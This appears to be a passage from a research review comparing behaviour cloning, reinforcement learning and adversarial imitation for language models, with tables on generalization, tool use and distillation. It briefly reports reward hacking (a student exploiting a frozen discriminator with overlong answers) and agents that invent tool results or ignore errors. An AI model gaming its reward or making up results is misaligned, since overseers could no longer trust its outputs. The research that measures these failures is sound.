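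The same applies to asking questions. A model with less knowledge than its demonstrator will ask too few, while one with more may ask for information it doesn't need. According to the essay, the first case is more dangerous because the model guesses and nothing alerts the user. The essay also predicts that the problem will persist in more capable models, since the cloning objective doesn't reward them for recognising the limits of their knowledge.

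The model's probabilities may still be accurate when its wording is overconfident. In the example, 0.4 may be exactly the right probability for 1931. That is little help to a reader who sees only the wording, and the probabilities can be wrong too. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tests models on invented people who were left out of training, and counts a hallucination when a model predicts their details worse than a model with no knowledge would. If there are ten equally likely birthplaces, a model with no knowledge spreads its probability evenly and has an average loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. A model that puts 0.91 on one place and 0.01 on each of the others has an average loss of about 4.2.

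Better demonstrations can narrow the gap in knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) limited the training answers to facts the model already had. This reduced hallucinations and preserved the model's general abilities, as expected from the essay's argument.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which new facts interfere with similar facts already in the model. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because both names were new to the model. Interference may explain errors about facts the model once knew, while borrowed confidence may explain errors on questions it could never answer.

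The essay suggests that reinforcement learning encourages calibration because overconfidence lowers reward, but this depends on how answers are scored. Suppose a guess has a 40 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing scores −0.2 on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer. If a wrong answer also scores 0, guessing averages 0.4, and training encourages the model to guess every time. The essay also warns that a model may learn to exploit flaws in its reward.

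### New rules for the same game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on changed rules. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, and then trained two copies of it further. One copy received more supervised fine-tuning, while the other received reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. A program checked the second copy's answers, gave it a reward and let it try again.

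In one task, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2, $10 + 8 + 4 + 2$ works under the old rule, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as $(11 - 8) \times 4 \times 2$.

The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Further tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

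| Change at test time | Shared starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for directions show accuracy per step. More fine-tuning made the model worse in every test, and in the text version of the route task it almost eliminated an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning always helped, but only by 3 to 3.5 percentage points when the card values changed. Much of that gain depended on repeated attempts. In a separate test on the text card game, training with ten attempts per problem raised performance under the new rule by about 6 points, compared with only 0.5 for training with one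 attempt.

Reinforcement learning also had to start from a suitable model. Without any fine-tuning, the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance under the new rule.

The checking program supplied the task's true reward, so this experiment doesn't compare cloning with adversarial imitation. Both copies were also frozen before the rules changed, so the result shows that practice under one rule can help a model follow another without further practice.

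### Was the training data to blame?

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to training prompts that never varied. If a jack is worth 10 in every example, the model can ignore the sentence that gives the jack's value.

The researchers tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When the prompt renamed the four moves, a cloned model's success rate fell from 98 per cent to zero. They then built a "fake" version whose prompt gave the new names but whose program accepted only the old ones, and the model succeeded 93 per cent of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept using the old names despite the prompt.

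They then varied the instructions during training, for example by naming the moves with random words. They also tried demonstrations with written-out reasoning. The table shows success rates for a model from the Qwen family:

| Training | Sokoban, old names | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger puzzle, two boxes | Cards, old values | Cards, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
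| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

Varying the prompts solved the renaming problem but hardly helped with the card values above 10 that Chu and colleagues had tested. Adding reasoning helped much more with those. With both changes, cloning did better than reinforcement learning in every column.

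Practice still contributed, because the written reasoning came from a model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these tests, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh tests.

Varying the prompts is like collecting demonstrations from several environments. In the lane example, pooling recordings from a sluggish and a responsive car produced an average gain that made the responsive car swing forever. A language model can avoid such averaging because it can infer from the prompt which rule applies.

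The amount of data also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually produces several answers to each question, while fine-tuning often uses only one. They trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per question led to a lower score. Fine-tuning on as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, gave comparable results. The score was higher still after fine-tuning on a mixture in which 90 per cent of the answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model.

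About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, yet adding them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contained useful correct steps. Their tests concern transfer between subjects rather than changed rules, so they are stronger evidence against the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" than against the original experiment. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise argues that the outcome depends on the data, the length of training and the model, and notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

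### Agents whose tools change

Language models that operate tools are closer to robots, because each action produces a response from outside the model. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained one agent by cloning and another by reinforcement learning, and then changed the tools. In one change, which closely resembles the lane example, a tool that had multiplied its input by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new factor. The cloned agent was more likely than the reinforcement-learning agent to use the old factor.

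The cloned agent also tended to ignore feedback. When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the agent often continued as if the call had worked and made up the result. Every call in its demonstrations had succeeded, so it could predict the next action without relying much on the tool's response. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually switched to the new tool.

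Both agents did badly when a task required using two tools in the opposite order, and both rarely refused impossible tasks. After a fatal error, the cloned agent typically answered as if the error had not happened. The other agent often acknowledged the error but then invented an answer. Its training had rewarded correct answers to solvable problems, so it had never been rewarded for admitting failure.

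Lv and colleagues then altered 30 per cent of the cloned agent's demonstrations. Some now included unexpected replies followed by a suitable correction, some ended in a refusal, and some used different names for the tools. The first three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unchanged tools:

| Agent | Familiar tool forbidden | Tool replaced | Tool order reversed | Impossible tasks refused |
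|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Cloned | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Cloned with altered demonstrations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Cloning can therefore teach an agent to react to feedback and to admit failure, if the demonstrations show how. But each alteration to the demonstrations mainly fixed the problem it resembled, so designers need some idea of what may change in the environment. For example, refusal examples alone raised the refusal rate to 99.2 per cent, but accuracy still fell by 36.5 points when a tool was replaced.

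Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five. For the larger of their two models, scores rose by 15 to 65 points in the training environment, but the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Training in a simulated grid world reduced the score on a shopping task from 28.6 to 10.3, while training on a search task raised it from 28.6 to 47.1.

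### Adversarial imitation of text

Some recent methods do apply adversarial imitation to language models. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. The student answers a prompt, and a discriminator scores both its answer and the teacher's. Training the discriminator minimises

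$$-\log \sigma\left(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's is 2 points higher. The student's score is its reward for reinforcement learning, and the two models keep training together, as in GAIL.

Another model, GPT-4o, graded the results. On prompts like those in training, the largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after cloning and 52.1 after adversarial training. On three other sets of prompts, cloning left its score unchanged or lowered it slightly, while adversarial training raised it by 1.3 to 1.7 points. These gains are small, but human judges also preferred the adversarial students in most comparisons. The cloned student shared more short phrases with the teacher but received lower grades, which suggests that it had copied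 the teacher's wording more than the quality of its answers.

The discriminator had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training the student by behaviour cloning first also helped, whereas Orsini and colleagues had found little benefit from this in simulated robots. Ye and colleagues think that without cloning first, the discriminator can tell the student from the teacher too easily.

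*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses adversarial imitation to teach reasoning from demonstrations that contain only questions and answers. The model writes its own reasoning and then an answer. A critic receives this answer and the demonstrator's, reasons about them, and either picks out the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The model is free to choose its own reasoning, much as state-only matching lets a robot choose its own actions.

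Having the critic compare pairs of answers and allowing ties helps keep training stable once the learner matches the demonstrator. At that point, a critic that judged answers one at a time could do no better than chance.

The table compares this method with cloning the answers and with reinforcement learning that uses a program to check them. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model:

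| Task and model size | Before training | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 7 | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the demonstrator's, 7 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker |

Cloning was at a disadvantage because the demonstrations contained no reasoning to copy. But the adversarial method also beat a version of reinforcement learning that let the model reason and rewarded it for making the demonstrator's answer more probable. That version reached 49.3 per cent on mathematics with the larger model. In the number game, the adversarially trained model learned to try a combination and backtrack when it was wrong, which the cloned model did not do.

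*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a discriminator trained only to separate the demonstrator's reasoning from the learner's may reward style rather than sound reasoning. Its method instead counts the learner's reasoning as good if it reaches the demonstrator's answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with a reward for correct answers.

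Neither Ye and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues changed the rules or tools after training. If a learner in the card game practised under a new rule that counted a jack as 11, the old demonstration for a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2 would still be $10 + 8 + 4 + 2$. A learner that wrote $(11 - 8) \times 4 \times 2$ would be right under the new rule, but a discriminator could identify it by its use of 11 and give it a low reward. A critic that read the new rule could check that the learner's answer was correct, but its training would still reward it for picking out the demonstrator's answer.
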